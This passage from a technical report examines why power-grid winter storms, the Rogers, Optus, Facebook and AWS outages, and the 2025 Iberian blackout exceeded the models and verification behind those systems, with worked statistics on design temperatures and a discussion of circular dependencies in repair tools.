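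Forecasters had underestimated that demand. The worst day-ahead forecast by any grid operator was 12.5 percent too low, and one in the Carolinas underestimated the peak by ten percent. For a utility expecting 30,000 megawatts, a ten percent error means finding another 3,000 within a day. A utility in the Southeast later added wind speed to its forecasting model. Wind draws heat out of buildings, so a model based on temperature alone will underestimate demand on a cold, windy day.

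Owners had also misjudged their plants. Before each winter, they documented the lowest temperature at which each unit could run. The joint federal inquiry into Elliott found that about 80 percent of the outages caused by freezing occurred at temperatures above those limits. Suppose a verifier had used the documented limits to prove that the Southeast would have enough generation at any temperature down to 10°F. Plants would still have failed even if the temperature had stayed above 10°F. Covering a wider range of temperatures would not have fixed the proof, because its model of how plants respond to cold was wrong.

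At the same time, national gas production dropped about 18 percent from the previous month's average, with especially large losses in Appalachia. The storm also disabled "blackstart" units, the few power plants that can start without electricity from the grid and that operators would have needed to recover from a complete collapse. Outages at 155 of these units on the eastern grid made just over 5,000 megawatts unavailable. A restoration plan that assumes blackstart units will be ready after a winter collapse is therefore vulnerable to a common-cause failure, because the same cold can both cause the collapse and disable the units.

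Utilities in the Southeast, including the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), shed 5,400 megawatts of load. That was 6 percent of the generation lost, so a fairly small improvement in the right places could have avoided the cuts. Load shedding begins only when reserves run out, so plants can perform poorly without causing it.

### January 2025

When four storms crossed the country in January 2025, the second version of the standard was in force, but some of its deadlines had not yet passed. The week of January 19 was the third-coldest winter week nationally since 2000. Several regions set winter demand records, but operators ordered no load shedding.

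They had prepared for plants to fail. Utilities in the Southeast began scheduling plants about five days before the cold arrived, and TVA scheduled every available unit. TVA also kept some plants running at low output, even when turning them off would have been cheaper, so that they would not have to start in the cold. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, called off maintenance and scheduled gas plants on the Friday before a holiday weekend so that their owners would buy fuel while it was still easy to find. At its peak, PJM exported 7,650 megawatts to its neighbors, nearly four times its average for a winter hour.

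Forecasts improved as well. No operator's day-ahead forecast was more than 9.2 percent too low at any point in the month, and every error at peak demand was below 3 percent. Progress had not been steady, though, since the largest miss of any recent storm, 14 percent, came in January 2024, after both Uri and Elliott.

### Fern as a success and a near miss

In September 2026, FERC announced the results of its joint review with NERC of that year's winter storms. The review found that the grid had performed strongly, with no significant disruption to electricity or gas, and credited earlier recommendations, the new standards and federal emergency orders. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) also credits transfers of power between regions. But Robb, quoted in FERC's announcement, warned that several problems had brought the system "close to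 the edge." In March he had called Fern a near miss.

Both descriptions can be true, since the review was about the outcome and Robb was describing how little margin remained. Between January 24 and February 3, grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts, including two at the third and highest level, one step from load shedding. RTO Insider reports that outages in PJM averaged 18 to 19 gigawatts, more than the 15.9 PJM had expected. New England's power plants burned about half of the region's stored oil, and for several days all of its gas-fired generation depended on deliveries of liquefied natural gas.

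The Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders, which can allow plants to exceed pollution limits or run past their planned closing dates. Robb told Congress that PJM and other operators reported material contributions from plants covered by the orders. The consultancy Grid Strategies counters in *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation* that the coal units kept open past their closing dates provided minimal support. Both claims may be true, because the orders also covered other plants. A grid that needs emergency permission to run some of its plants has less margin than its plant count suggests.

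Texas had an easier time. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that the state issued no emergency alert and made no appeal for conservation. ERCOT estimated that large users cut their demand by nearly 9,000 megawatts, mostly at oil and gas operations and cryptocurrency mines. Without those cuts, the peak on Monday morning would have been 84,558 megawatts, about 10 percent above the estimated peak demand in February 2021.

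### Milder weather, better equipment, better models or more caution

Milder weather accounts for part of the improvement, as FERC and NERC acknowledge. Texas weather stations recorded an average of 6.4 consecutive days at or below freezing in February 2021, compared with 1.7 in the worst of the January 2025 storms. In the Southeast, the January 2025 cold lasted slightly longer than Elliott's, but the steepest temperature drops were only about half as large. Fern was also less cold than forecast, and school and business closures reduced demand. Yet PJM described the cold of early 2026 as its strongest sustained cold period since the 1990s, so milder weather is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

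The best evidence that equipment has improved comes from Texas, which made winter protection mandatory after 2021. ERCOT has carried out 4,079 inspections. According to Power Magazine, outages at plants other than wind and solar stayed near 8,000 to 10,000 megawatts in three storms in 2024 and 2025, compared with more than 30,000 during Uri. None of those storms lasted as long as Uri, but the consistent results are encouraging.

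Some of the fixes also address silent failures like the one at FirstEnergy in 2003. Plants keep pipes warm with electric heating cables, and many relied on a single indicator light to show that a circuit was working. The light could burn out without anyone noticing. Several owners have replaced these lights with monitors that report the condition of each circuit to the control room.

Nationally, the evidence is weaker. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) reports that 99 percent of winter capacity can operate at its required cold temperature. That figure relies on owners' reports about their plants, and the limits owners had documented proved unreliable during Elliott. Freezing caused 18 percent of the outages with a known cause in January 2025, down from 44 percent in 2021. But owners had reported a cause for only 42 percent of the January 2025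 outages when FERC and NERC collected the data.

Mechanical and electrical faults made up 54 percent of the outages with a known cause, and FERC and NERC call them a "critical and persistent gap." Nobody has fully explained how cold contributes to them. In February 2025, a Texas plant lost a transformer because the oil ran low in a device that adjusts its voltage. The plant had not listed the device as vulnerable to cold, and no one responded immediately to a low-oil alarm the day before. ERCOT then told owners to add such devices to their lists, but the lists still can't include weaknesses that no one has noticed.

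Better forecasting helped, but less than the drop in outages did. TVA's forecast error fell from 4.25 percent in Elliott to 2.73 percent in January 2025, a difference of about 730 megawatts on a peak of 48,000. Outages on the eastern grid fell by about 33,000 megawatts over the same period. New England's operator made a more fundamental change after the winter of 2017–18 by developing a 21-day energy forecast (ISO Newswire, *Winter 2025/2026 recap*, 2026). Operators cannot tell from a forecast of a single peak whether stored fuel will last through a long cold spell, such as the 19-day one in early 2026.

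Models of plant performance are still too optimistic. According to Grid Strategies, PJM's gas plants produced 82 percent of their accredited capacity during Fern's peak. Accredited capacity is the amount planners count on. The shortfall was about 14,000 megawatts.

More conservative operation therefore best explains why nobody ordered load shedding. Plants still failed in very large numbers in 2025 and 2026, and the models still underestimated some of the failures, but operators had scheduled enough extra generation to cover them. Running extra plants protects against a frozen sensing line, a tripped transformer or a wrong forecast, without the operator having to predict which will occur. In Texas, better equipment probably mattered as much as caution, while milder weather made it easier both to keep plants running and to cover failures.

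This protection requires spare plants, which may become scarcer. NERC expects winter peak demand in North America to grow by 245 gigawatts over ten years, faster than supply. *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, November 2026) reported that Robb still saw "serious reliability risks" in winter.

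## Weather records, a changing climate and the temperatures equipment is designed for

An owner who wants a power plant to run through the winter must decide how cold a winter to prepare for. Engineers usually use a record of past weather to calculate a design value, a temperature that the site will rarely fall below. This value may be wrong because the record is short or the climate has changed, and even a correct value is little help if the plant freezes at a milder temperature.

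### From a weather record to a design value

Suppose an engineer has hourly temperatures from a nearby airport. The engineer picks out the coldest hour of each winter and fits a probability distribution to these values. The standard choice is the generalized extreme value distribution, which describes the largest value in each of many long blocks of data. Because cold extremes are minimums, the engineer reverses the sign and works with x, the negative of the temperature. The probability that a winter's extreme stays at or below x is

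F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ is a typical winter's extreme, σ measures how much the extremes vary, and ξ controls how likely very large values are. The return level for T years is the value that a winter exceeds with probability 1/T. In the simplest case, where ξ approaches zero, it is

x_T = μ − σ ln(−ln(1 − 1/T)).

Suppose the typical coldest hour is 18°F and σ is 5°F. For T = 100, the logarithmic term is −4.60, so the hundred-year temperature is 18 − 5 × 4.60 = −5°F.

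The chance that a hundred-year event will happen at least once in a plant's 30-year life is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 percent.

The estimate is also much less certain when the record is short. Even if the engineer knows that ξ is zero, the standard error of the hundred-year level is about 4.04σ/√n for a record of n winters. With 70 winters, 95 percent of such estimates would fall between about −10 and 0°F. With 20 winters, the range widens to between −14 and 4°F. An engineer whose estimate was 4°F would believe the site gets colder than that once a century, when it actually does so about once in 17 years. In practice ξ is unknown too, which widens the range further. The analysts who set the benchmark solar storm faced the same difficulty with 21 years of readings.

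### How rare the 2021 cold was

Whether the cold of February 2021 had a precedent in Texas determines whether planners lacked a record of such cold or failed to use the one they had. Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021), in *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?*, examined the question with temperatures going back to 1950. For each hour and place, they calculated how far the temperature was below 65°F, a standard indoor temperature, as a rough measure of the need for heating. They averaged the results over ERCOT's area, weighted by 2020 population, to estimate how much heating each earlier storm would have required if it had struck in 2020. They then fitted an extreme value distribution to the winters through 2020, leaving out 2021 so that the storm could not affect the estimate of its own rarity.

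Over the worst six hours, the storm of December 1989 was much more severe than the one in 2021, and the storm of February 1951 was nearly as severe as the 2021 storm. Over two days, the 1989 and 2021 storms were about equal, and the storm of December 1983 came close. The 2011 storm, which led to the federal advice that many plant owners ignored, was much less severe, so an owner who had prepared only for a repeat of it would have been unready for 2021.

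FERC and NERC made a simpler comparison that supports the same conclusion. The temperature in Houston fell to 7°F in 1989 and to 10°F in 2021. In December 1983, the Dallas–Fort Worth area stayed below freezing for 12.3 days, while the longest freeze they list for 2021 lasted just under seven days.

Some places did have exceptional cold in 2021. Doss-Gollin and colleagues found return periods below 50 years across most of ERCOT's area, but rarer cold in a band from south-central to southeast Texas, which contained a substantial share of the state's people and gas-fired plants. A later study, described in Texas Climate News' *Texas could have foreseen 2021 cold-wave disaster, new study concludes* (2022), found that in some spots the cold lasted longer than any on record, but still concluded that Texas could have foreseen the disaster.

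The evidence therefore points more to neglected data than to a changed climate. The exact return periods depend on the statistical method, and Doss-Gollin and colleagues did not account for freezing rain. But their main findings held when they used two other sets of temperature data, and the temperature records show without any curve fitting that 1989 was about as cold as 2021. The 1989 storm caused less than three hours of rolling blackouts in Texas, so temperature alone cannot explain the days of load shedding in 2021. The state's population had also nearly doubled by then, according to Texas Climate News, so the grid had far more people to serve.

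The start date of a weather record can matter as much as the statistics. A record that begins in 2000 leaves out the storms of 1951, 1983 and 1989, which one beginning in 1950 would include.

### Warmer winters and disputed cold outbreaks

The return level formula assumes that μ, σ and ξ stay constant. Under nonstationarity they change, so engineers using an old record may overestimate or underestimate future risk. As summers warm, for example, engineers who rely on past summers will underestimate the heat that equipment will have to withstand.

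Severe cold is harder to predict. Doss-Gollin and colleagues describe a broad consensus that cold extremes should become less frequent in most places as the world warms. Scientists disagree about whether warming in the Arctic could partly offset this trend farther south. The disagreement centers on the polar vortex, a seasonal mass of cold air that circles high above the Arctic (The Texas Tribune, 2021).

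The Arctic is warming faster than the rest of the planet, which reduces the temperature difference between north and south. Some scientists argue that this disturbs the polar vortex and the jet stream, letting cold air move south more often. Skeptics reply that natural variation alone could produce a run of severe outbreaks, and that Arctic air is itself warmer than it used to be. Natural patterns such as El Niño and La Niña also affect Texas winters, so a short record may happen to cover a mild period. Doss-Gollin and Farnham (2021) left open whether such cold snaps will become more frequent, but argued that they have been common enough in Texas history that designers should account for them.

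The dispute matters to engineers because a small change in variability can outweigh a larger change in the average, and is harder to detect in a short record. In the example above, suppose the typical coldest hour warms from 18 to 21°F. If σ stays at 5°F, a temperature of −5°F occurs about once in 180 years instead of once in 100. But if σ rises to 6°F, it occurs about once in 77 years, even though winters are milder on average.

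The consequences of a given temperature also change as people move to Texas and change how they heat their homes. Doss-Gollin and colleagues cite a state projection that the population will grow by 40 percent between 2020 and 2050, and they expect this growth to affect peak heating demand much more than climate change will. If each person needed the same amount of electric heat, a storm identical to 2021's would require 40 percent more electric heat in total. About 55 percent of homes and commercial buildings in Texas already use electric heating, and plans to cut carbon emissions would increase that share.

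Without power cuts, electricity demand in Texas in February 2021 would have peaked at an estimated 2,000 megawatts above ERCOT's previous record for any season, although planners had long treated summer as the critical season. A design temperature might therefore remain correct for decades while the demand forecast paired with it becomes badly outdated.

### The coldest 0.2 percent of winter hours

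The winter standard EOP-012 uses a percentile instead of a return level. Each owner must calculate an "extreme cold weather temperature" for every generating unit. The standard defines it as the lowest 0.2 percentile of hourly temperatures in December, January and February, from the start of 2000 to the date of the calculation.

These three months contain 2,160 hours in an ordinary year, so on average about 4.3 hours each winter fall below the threshold. However, the coldest hours come mostly in a few storms. A complete record from January 2000 through February 2026 has about 57,700 hours from these months, and 0.2 percent of them is about 115. If five storms accounted for all 115, each storm would average 23 hours below the threshold. A plant that could run at its threshold temperature but no lower would comply with the rule, yet might be out of service for most of a day in each storm.

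The temperature can also fall far below the threshold. In a worked example, NERC's *Calculating Extreme Cold Weather Temperature* (2024) uses about ten winters of readings from one weather station. The threshold is about 2°F, but 35 hours in the sample were colder, and the coldest was −11°F.

The inquiry into the 2011 blackouts recommended designing new plants for the lowest temperature ever recorded in the nearest city. NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness* (2022) explains why the standard's drafters rejected that approach. A single faulty or freak reading might force owners to design too conservatively, and owners could more easily prove compliance from past operation if the threshold were slightly milder. The drafters started the record in 2000 because the National Weather Service finished modernizing its stations that year, making reliable hourly data widely available.

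Both choices make the rule easier to apply but weaker. Concern about a faulty reading justifies checking the data or discarding a few hours, but not a hundred. The starting date excludes the Texas storms of 1983 and 1989. The record now includes the 2021 storm, but a Texas owner who used this formula in 2020 would have had none of the three storms in the data.

Under the drafters' definition, a failure below the threshold is not a "reliability event," a failure that requires the owner to draw up a plan to fix the problem. NAGF's *Determining Extreme Cold Weather Temperature* (2025), proposed guidance from an industry forum for plant owners, describes the threshold as the lowest temperature at which owners must be able to operate. FERC reaffirmed the definition in June 2024.

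NERC's *Extreme Cold Weather Preparedness and Operations* standard offers some protection against a changing climate. It requires owners to recalculate the threshold at least every five years. If the threshold has fallen, they must update their plans and, where necessary, their equipment. Even if mild winters have raised it, the plant's winter plan must include the lowest value they have ever calculated.

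### Missing readings and contradictory limits

The calculation is simple, but missing readings from the coldest hours can change the result. In one of NAGF's examples, two missing hourly readings move the threshold from 32°F to just above it. That can exempt a unit from the requirements to install freeze protection, because they don't apply to units with a threshold above 32°F.

NERC's October 2025 filing gives reported thresholds above freezing for units with about 45,000 megawatts of capacity, or 4 percent of the total. Most of these units were in places where that is plausible, such as southern Florida and coastal California. The few doubtful cases were in northern Texas and southern Utah and Nevada, where most neighboring units had thresholds below freezing. NERC plans to check these calculations through its regional compliance work.

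Owners also reported the lowest air temperature at which each unit can operate. For units totaling 46,013 megawatts, this limit was warmer than the threshold. Yet owners listed only 11,913 megawatts as unable to operate at the threshold, so they must have reported that units totaling at least 34,000 megawatts could run below their stated limits.

Some of these reports may be correct. A unit inside a heated building can run when the air outside is below its limit, and one that is already running can stay warm with its own heat. Other limits may be out of date because owners have improved their plants without revising the figures. NERC warns that grid operators may be using incorrect limits in their short-term planning. In August 2026, ERCOT asked plant owners to review the temperature limits they had on file (*Resource Entity Cold Weather Operating Limits Review and Update*, 2026).

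### Planning for older and longer storms

A newer standard for transmission planners, TPL-008, uses a longer record. FERC ordered it in June 2023, and it began to take effect in April 2026. Texas RE (2025), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, says planners must simulate extreme heat and cold, test how sensitive the results are to their assumptions, and prepare a remedy if the grid fails to meet the standard. According to FERC, the scenarios must account for which plants are likely to be available in such weather.

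NERC's *Extreme Heat and Cold Weather Benchmark Events Example* (2024) supplies weather data to help planners choose a storm or heat wave to simulate. The data cover 1980 to 2022, a period that includes 1983 and 1989. In a presentation on this work, NERC (2024) advised against choosing an event by its most extreme hour and recommended looking at temperatures over hours or days. This addresses a weakness of ERCOT's forecast for the winter of 2021, which considered only the peak. The project does not cover wildfires, droughts that reduce hydropower, or long periods with little wind or sun.

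The two standards may not fit together well. A transmission planner can test the grid against a storm like that of 1989, but the plants in the simulation need only meet a threshold calculated from weather since 2000. EOP-012 does not require every compliant plant to keep running through such a storm. The planner would need to know how each plant performs below its threshold, which the owner's obligation does not cover.

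### Plants that froze above their design temperatures

Even a conservative design temperature protects the grid only if plants can operate at it. In February 2021, according to FERC and NERC, 81 percent of the outages caused by freezing occurred while the air was warmer than the unit's stated design temperature. The units involved had about 63,000 megawatts of capacity. Timing explains part of this, because a plant may fail while the temperature is still falling. But half of the units that froze never experienced a temperature below their design value during the storm.

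One likely reason is that the design temperatures did not account for wind. Wind removes heat from a pipe faster, though it cannot cool the pipe below air temperature. A heating cable that keeps a pipe above freezing in still air at 10°F may not do so at 20°F in a strong wind. The investigators of the 2011 blackouts had already described this effect. Rain, sleet and snow also cause trouble by soaking insulation or coating equipment with ice. When FERC and NERC compared five severe cold spells since 1983, they found moderate winds in all of them and freezing precipitation in four.

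A better weather record would not have helped here, or with the similar failures in Winter Storm Elliott. Suppose that cold beyond the design temperature comes in one winter out of 100, and that a milder freeze comes in one winter out of 10, with a 20 percent chance that enough plants fail at temperatures within their stated limits to cause a shortage. A proof that assumes neither the extreme cold nor these plant failures will happen has a model error rate, ε, of about 0.03 a year. Two-thirds of that comes from the plant failures (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), and only tests and operating experience can show whether the 20 percent is right.

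EOP-012 now accounts for wind, but sets a firm requirement only for new plants. Units that enter service from October 2027 must be able to run at their threshold temperature for 12 hours in a sustained wind of 20 miles per hour, unless the owner documents an accepted reason why they cannot. The period may be shorter for intermittent sources such as solar farms. Older units must also be able to run at their threshold temperature, but the standard sets no minimum duration or wind speed for them, and their owners decide how much wind protection they need.

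## Telecom and cloud outages in which the repair tools depended on the failed network

Engineers design every part of a telephone or cloud network, down to each router's configuration and each control program's code, so in principle they could model it exactly, unlike the weather. Yet between 2021 and 2025, faulty changes and hidden defects shut down Facebook and the national networks of two telephone companies, Rogers in Canada and Optus in Australia, and disrupted much of Amazon's cloud. All four recoveries were slower because repair tools or staff depended on something that had failed.

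### Too many routes

A router forwards data according to a table of routes. Companies exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and the full internet table has hundreds of thousands of entries. Inside a company's network, routers use another protocol to share a much shorter list. Because a router's memory is limited, operators filter the routes that pass from BGP into the internal protocol.

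In July 2022, Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to the core network that carried both its mobile and fixed-line services. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecom regulator, traces that month's outage to a configuration cleanup on the distribution routers, which feed the core. At 4:43 a.m. on July 8, staff deleted a filter, and the routers' standard settings then let internet routes flood into the core. Core equipment began failing within two minutes, and by 4:58 none of the core routers could process traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

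Other telecom companies had made similar mistakes, and the industry had developed safeguards. One was a limit on how many routes a core router will accept, which Rogers had not set.

Optus's routers did have a limit on the number of routes they would accept. On November 8, 2023, its parent company, Singtel, was upgrading software at an internet exchange in North America, so Optus received routes through a different Singtel router than usual. The number of routes jumped, and about 90 Optus routers disconnected themselves to avoid an overload. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* quotes the company's explanation that the limits were defaults set by the manufacturer, Cisco. Optus's chief executive told a Senate inquiry that her team had not known about this failsafe. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* estimates that the outage affected 10.2 million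 subscribers. Optus declared the outage over after about 12 hours.

Each router protected itself, as each relay in Quebec had protected its compensator in 1989, and the shared setting produced a common-cause failure. A limit therefore helps only if engineers also choose the right response to reaching it. The router could reject the extra routes and keep using those it has, or it could disconnect. Disconnecting makes sense when one router is faulty and its neighbors can carry its traffic, but not when 90 routers would disconnect at once.

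In both outages, many customers could not reach emergency services even though competitors' networks were working. A phone should switch to another company's network when its own is unavailable. But Rogers's radio towers and some of Optus's 3G towers kept transmitting after their core networks failed, so many phones still detected a signal and stayed connected to towers that could not complete a call. Australia's regulator found that Optus had failed to provide emergency calling to 2,145 people and fined it A$12 million, according to Mobile World Live's *Optus fined after emergency call outage*.

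### Past success as evidence

Rogers initially rated its upgrade as high risk. As the early phases succeeded, an algorithm lowered the rating, reaching low risk for the phase that included the filter deletion. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher-level approval.

Five successes in a row are weak evidence, even if every phase is equally risky. If each change fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest value of *p* that gives this record at least a 5 percent chance is

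p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After five successes and no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is 45 percent. After 15, it is still 18 percent. The algorithm also did not account for the particular danger of changing a route filter, which the earlier successes did little to rule out.

Optus had completed 15 similar upgrades successfully before a firewall upgrade in September 2025 blocked emergency calls, according to The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*. Hundreds of people could not get through. Manekar and Lahiri (2025) report that the failure led to two deaths and that an independent review found at least ten mistakes in the upgrade. Optus's routine monitoring did not show that emergency calls were failing, and staff did not look closely at early alerts. The company took about 13 hours to notice the problem.

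### A bug in the audit tool

During routine maintenance on October 4, 2021, a command meant to assess the capacity of Facebook's backbone, the network that links its data centers, disconnected the entire backbone. DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* quotes the company's explanation that an automatic audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. The tool's job of blocking dangerous commands resembled that of the "gatekeeper" in the original plan for ARIA's Safeguarded AI program.

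The failure then spread to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. When Facebook's DNS servers could not reach the data centers, they withdrew the BGP announcements that other networks used to find them. This rule makes sense when one site loses its connection, because traffic can go to another site. But with the backbone down, it made working servers unreachable everywhere. Communications of the ACM quotes a Facebook executive's account of this second failure. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus were down for about seven hours.

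### How AWS lost a database's address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software services to other companies. Many of its services rely on DynamoDB, a database whose DNS records change so often that AWS manages them automatically. A program called the Planner writes plans for directing traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. The copies run in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

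AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this automation failed on October 19, 2025. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, adds details. The cause was a race condition, the same type of flaw that stalled FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. With Howard's illustrative plan numbers, the sequence was roughly as follows:

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 110 and confirms that it is newer than the plan in use.
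2. The first Enactor repeatedly fails to get the lock it needs to update DynamoDB's address. Meanwhile, the other two install newer plans, up to 145.
3. The first Enactor finally gets the lock and installs plan 110, without repeating its check.
4. Another Enactor, which has just installed plan 145, deletes much older plans, including 110.

DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia no longer pointed to any servers. The next update should have corrected this, but each update also had to save a reference to the current plan so that operators could return to it. That plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle its absence, so every later update failed. Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that the multiple Enactors, the lock, the cleanup and the saved reference were all meant to make the system more reliable.

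Engineers restored DynamoDB's address after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Much of the delay involved EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 can start new virtual servers on a physical server only if a management program regularly renews a "lease" on that machine. The program needed DynamoDB to renew leases, so they expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, there were too many expired leases to restore before the attempts timed out.

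Suppose the program can process 1,000 requests a minute and each request expires after 10 minutes. It can clear a backlog of 8,000 in eight minutes. With a backlog of 25,000, it completes the first 10,000 in time, but the other 15,000 expire and new requests join the queue behind them. If the program still processes the expired requests, it spends another 15 minutes on them, and the new ones expire too. It then stays permanently busy and restores nothing, even though the original problem is gone.

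AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted the program's machines, which cleared the queues. A backlog of network updates then made health checks fail on working equipment. An automatic system removed some of that equipment from service until engineers turned the system off. AWS does not say how many people the outage affected, but InfoQ (2025) reports that it hit most services in AWS's most popular region.

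### What AWS had verified

AWS is a prominent user of formal methods, which use mathematics to check designs and software. Brooker and Desai's *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* describes two main levels of assurance. Teams working on storage, databases and computing, including those behind DynamoDB and EC2, have checked designs with formal models. For a few critical parts, AWS has also proved properties of the code itself, including for Cedar, a language for access permissions, and for the boundary between Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and the software inside them.

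The DNS management system failed first, and Howard said that AWS had no formal model of it, although it had many of other parts of DynamoDB. The outage therefore shows how little one can infer about a particular component from a company's general use of formal methods. It does not show that a formally verified component failed.

After the outage, AWS modeled the system in TLA+, a language for describing all the states a system can enter. A program called a model checker then searches those states for one that violates a stated rule, for example, that the plan in use must exist. The number of possible orders of events grows quickly. Three programs of five steps each can interleave in 15! ÷ (5!)³ = 756,756 orders.

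The model showed that the original design was correct. Later software changes had introduced the race, so a model from the design stage would not have caught it. Younas (2025) reproduced the race with a different model checker and acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, since anyone who builds a model after an outage already knows which details matter.

AWS then used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the new model with the code that was running that day. Some of the differences were harmless simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. Engineers fixed the code and repeated the comparison before turning the automation back on. AWS also has a tool called PObserve, which checks records of a running system against a formal specification and can therefore act as a runtime monitor for systems that have one.

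A correct Enactor would have prevented the outage, but verifying it would not have shown whether EC2 could recover from a long loss of DynamoDB. Brooker and Desai describe "metastable" failures, in which a system stays stuck after the original trigger has gone, and say traditional formal models do not capture them well. Engineers usually use such models to prove that nothing bad happens or that something good eventually happens. AWS increasingly uses simulation to study metastable failures, but Brooker and Desai say the tools are still at an early stage.

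### Locked out of the repair

All four operators had planned their recovery on the assumption that some part of the system would still work.

| Operator | What was unavailable | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rogers | Remote access and company phones, both of which relied on the core | Traveled to the routers and sent out rivals' SIM cards |
| Optus | About 100 devices that needed a manual restart | Rebooted them at 14 locations |
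| Facebook | Email, internal messages and door badges | Sent engineers into the data centers |
| AWS | Repair tools that relied on the Enactor | Fixed some tools first, then restored the address by hand |

Rogers had a separate management network for reaching its equipment, but that network ran over the same core. The company's operations center had no backup connection through another provider. Without the routers' error logs, staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night, and they at first concentrated on the core routers, although the fault was in the distribution routers.

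AWS had anticipated part of the problem. Its other teams often use DynamoDB to coordinate programs, but the DynamoDB team built the Enactor's lock from DNS records so that the Enactor could work while DynamoDB was down. The team had also practiced for a stop in updates. However, many of its tools still depended on the Enactor, which had now failed. Hundreds of alarms were also sounding, and engineers needed 15 minutes to find the one that identified the cause.

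Operators can look for circular dependencies in advance by listing what each repair requires, then what those things require, and checking whether the list leads back to the system under repair. At Facebook, engineers had to enter buildings to fix the network, and Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff were locked out because their digital badges had stopped working. A computer can easily search for such loops if someone has recorded all the dependencies, but a list of network equipment may omit other systems the repair requires, such as door access.

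Drills that cover a large enough failure can reveal what the lists omit. Optus had rehearsed losing Western Australia but not its whole network, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*. Rogers' drills had not exposed its lack of backup communications. Grid operators do plan for restarting after a complete blackout, but Winter Storm Elliott showed that cold can disable the plants they would need.

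### What a verified configuration would have caught

The Rogers outage is the clearest case for verification. A verifier with an accurate model of the filters, the standard settings and the routers' capacity could have checked that no core router would receive more routes than it could hold, and it would have rejected the filter deletion. But a verifier that checked only whether traffic had a path to its destination might have approved the deletion, because extra routes do not remove paths until a router crashes. Rogers would also have had to run the check on changes it considered low risk.

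At Optus, the model would have needed the manufacturer's default limits, which the staff did not know about. Cisco said its routers "performed as configured," so a proof that they followed their configuration would have been correct but unhelpful. If the model had also assumed that Singtel would send the usual number of routes, the network would have passed. A conservative overapproximation that allowed many more routes could have shown that all 90 routers might disconnect together. The assumption about Singtel plays the same role as Imperial's assumption about its neighbors' power flows in 2011.

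Facebook would have needed to verify the effect of each command before running it, which was roughly what its audit tool was for. Verifying the existing configuration would not have been enough, because the command changed it. Trying to prove the tool's code correct might have exposed the bug, but Facebook has not described the bug in enough detail to tell. If the tool correctly followed an incomplete rule, the proof would have succeeded and the backbone would still have gone down.

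At AWS, every plan could have been valid when the Planner wrote it. The failure came from the order in which programs installed and deleted the plans, so engineers needed to verify the software as well as the configuration, and to repeat the verification whenever the software changed.

The missing information was easier to obtain than in most of the grid failures, because it didn't require estimating a hundred-year storm or measuring tree growth. Cisco knew its default settings, and AWS had the Enactor's code. But each operator would still have had to combine such details in one model and keep it current. Unlike the physics of a power line, the rules of a network can change overnight with a software update.

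Networks also contain many copies of the same software or settings. The copies protect against a broken machine or a fire at one site, but they can all share the same logical mistake. At Optus, 90 routers responded to an overload in the same way, and at AWS, none of the three Enactors could install a new plan once the current one had disappeared.

All four operators had fixes available once they understood the cause. The CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator, concluded that Rogers had addressed the cause of its outage (*Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball*, 2024). Optus changed its router settings and told the Senate inquiry it was "fully confident" that the same type of failure could not happen again (Parliament of Australia, *Optus' response to the network outage*). Those settings did not protect against the faulty firewall upgrade that blocked emergency calls less than two years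 later.

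## The 2025 Iberian blackout and other mass disconnections that grid models did not predict

Optus lost its network when 90 routers disconnected themselves at the same time, at limits its staff did not know about. Power plants in Spain disconnected themselves in much the same way on April 28, 2025. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from a panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by voltage rising too high rather than falling too low.

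### Calming the oscillations

Solar and wind output was normal for a spring day, and Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, voltages became more variable from about 9:00, and shortly after 10:30 part of the 400-kilovolt network came close to 435 kilovolts, the Spanish upper limit. Just after 11:00, voltages at some substations rose by about 30 kilovolts in five minutes. Railway transformers at two substations in Zaragoza disconnected, even though the transmission voltage there was within limits. In *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, called this a possible prelude to the blackout.

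At 12:03, power and voltage began to oscillate about 0.6 times a second. Red Eléctrica traced the oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz, near the Portuguese border, and suspected a fault in the plant's controls. A slower oscillation followed at 12:19, in which the generators of Spain and Portugal swung against those of eastern Europe.

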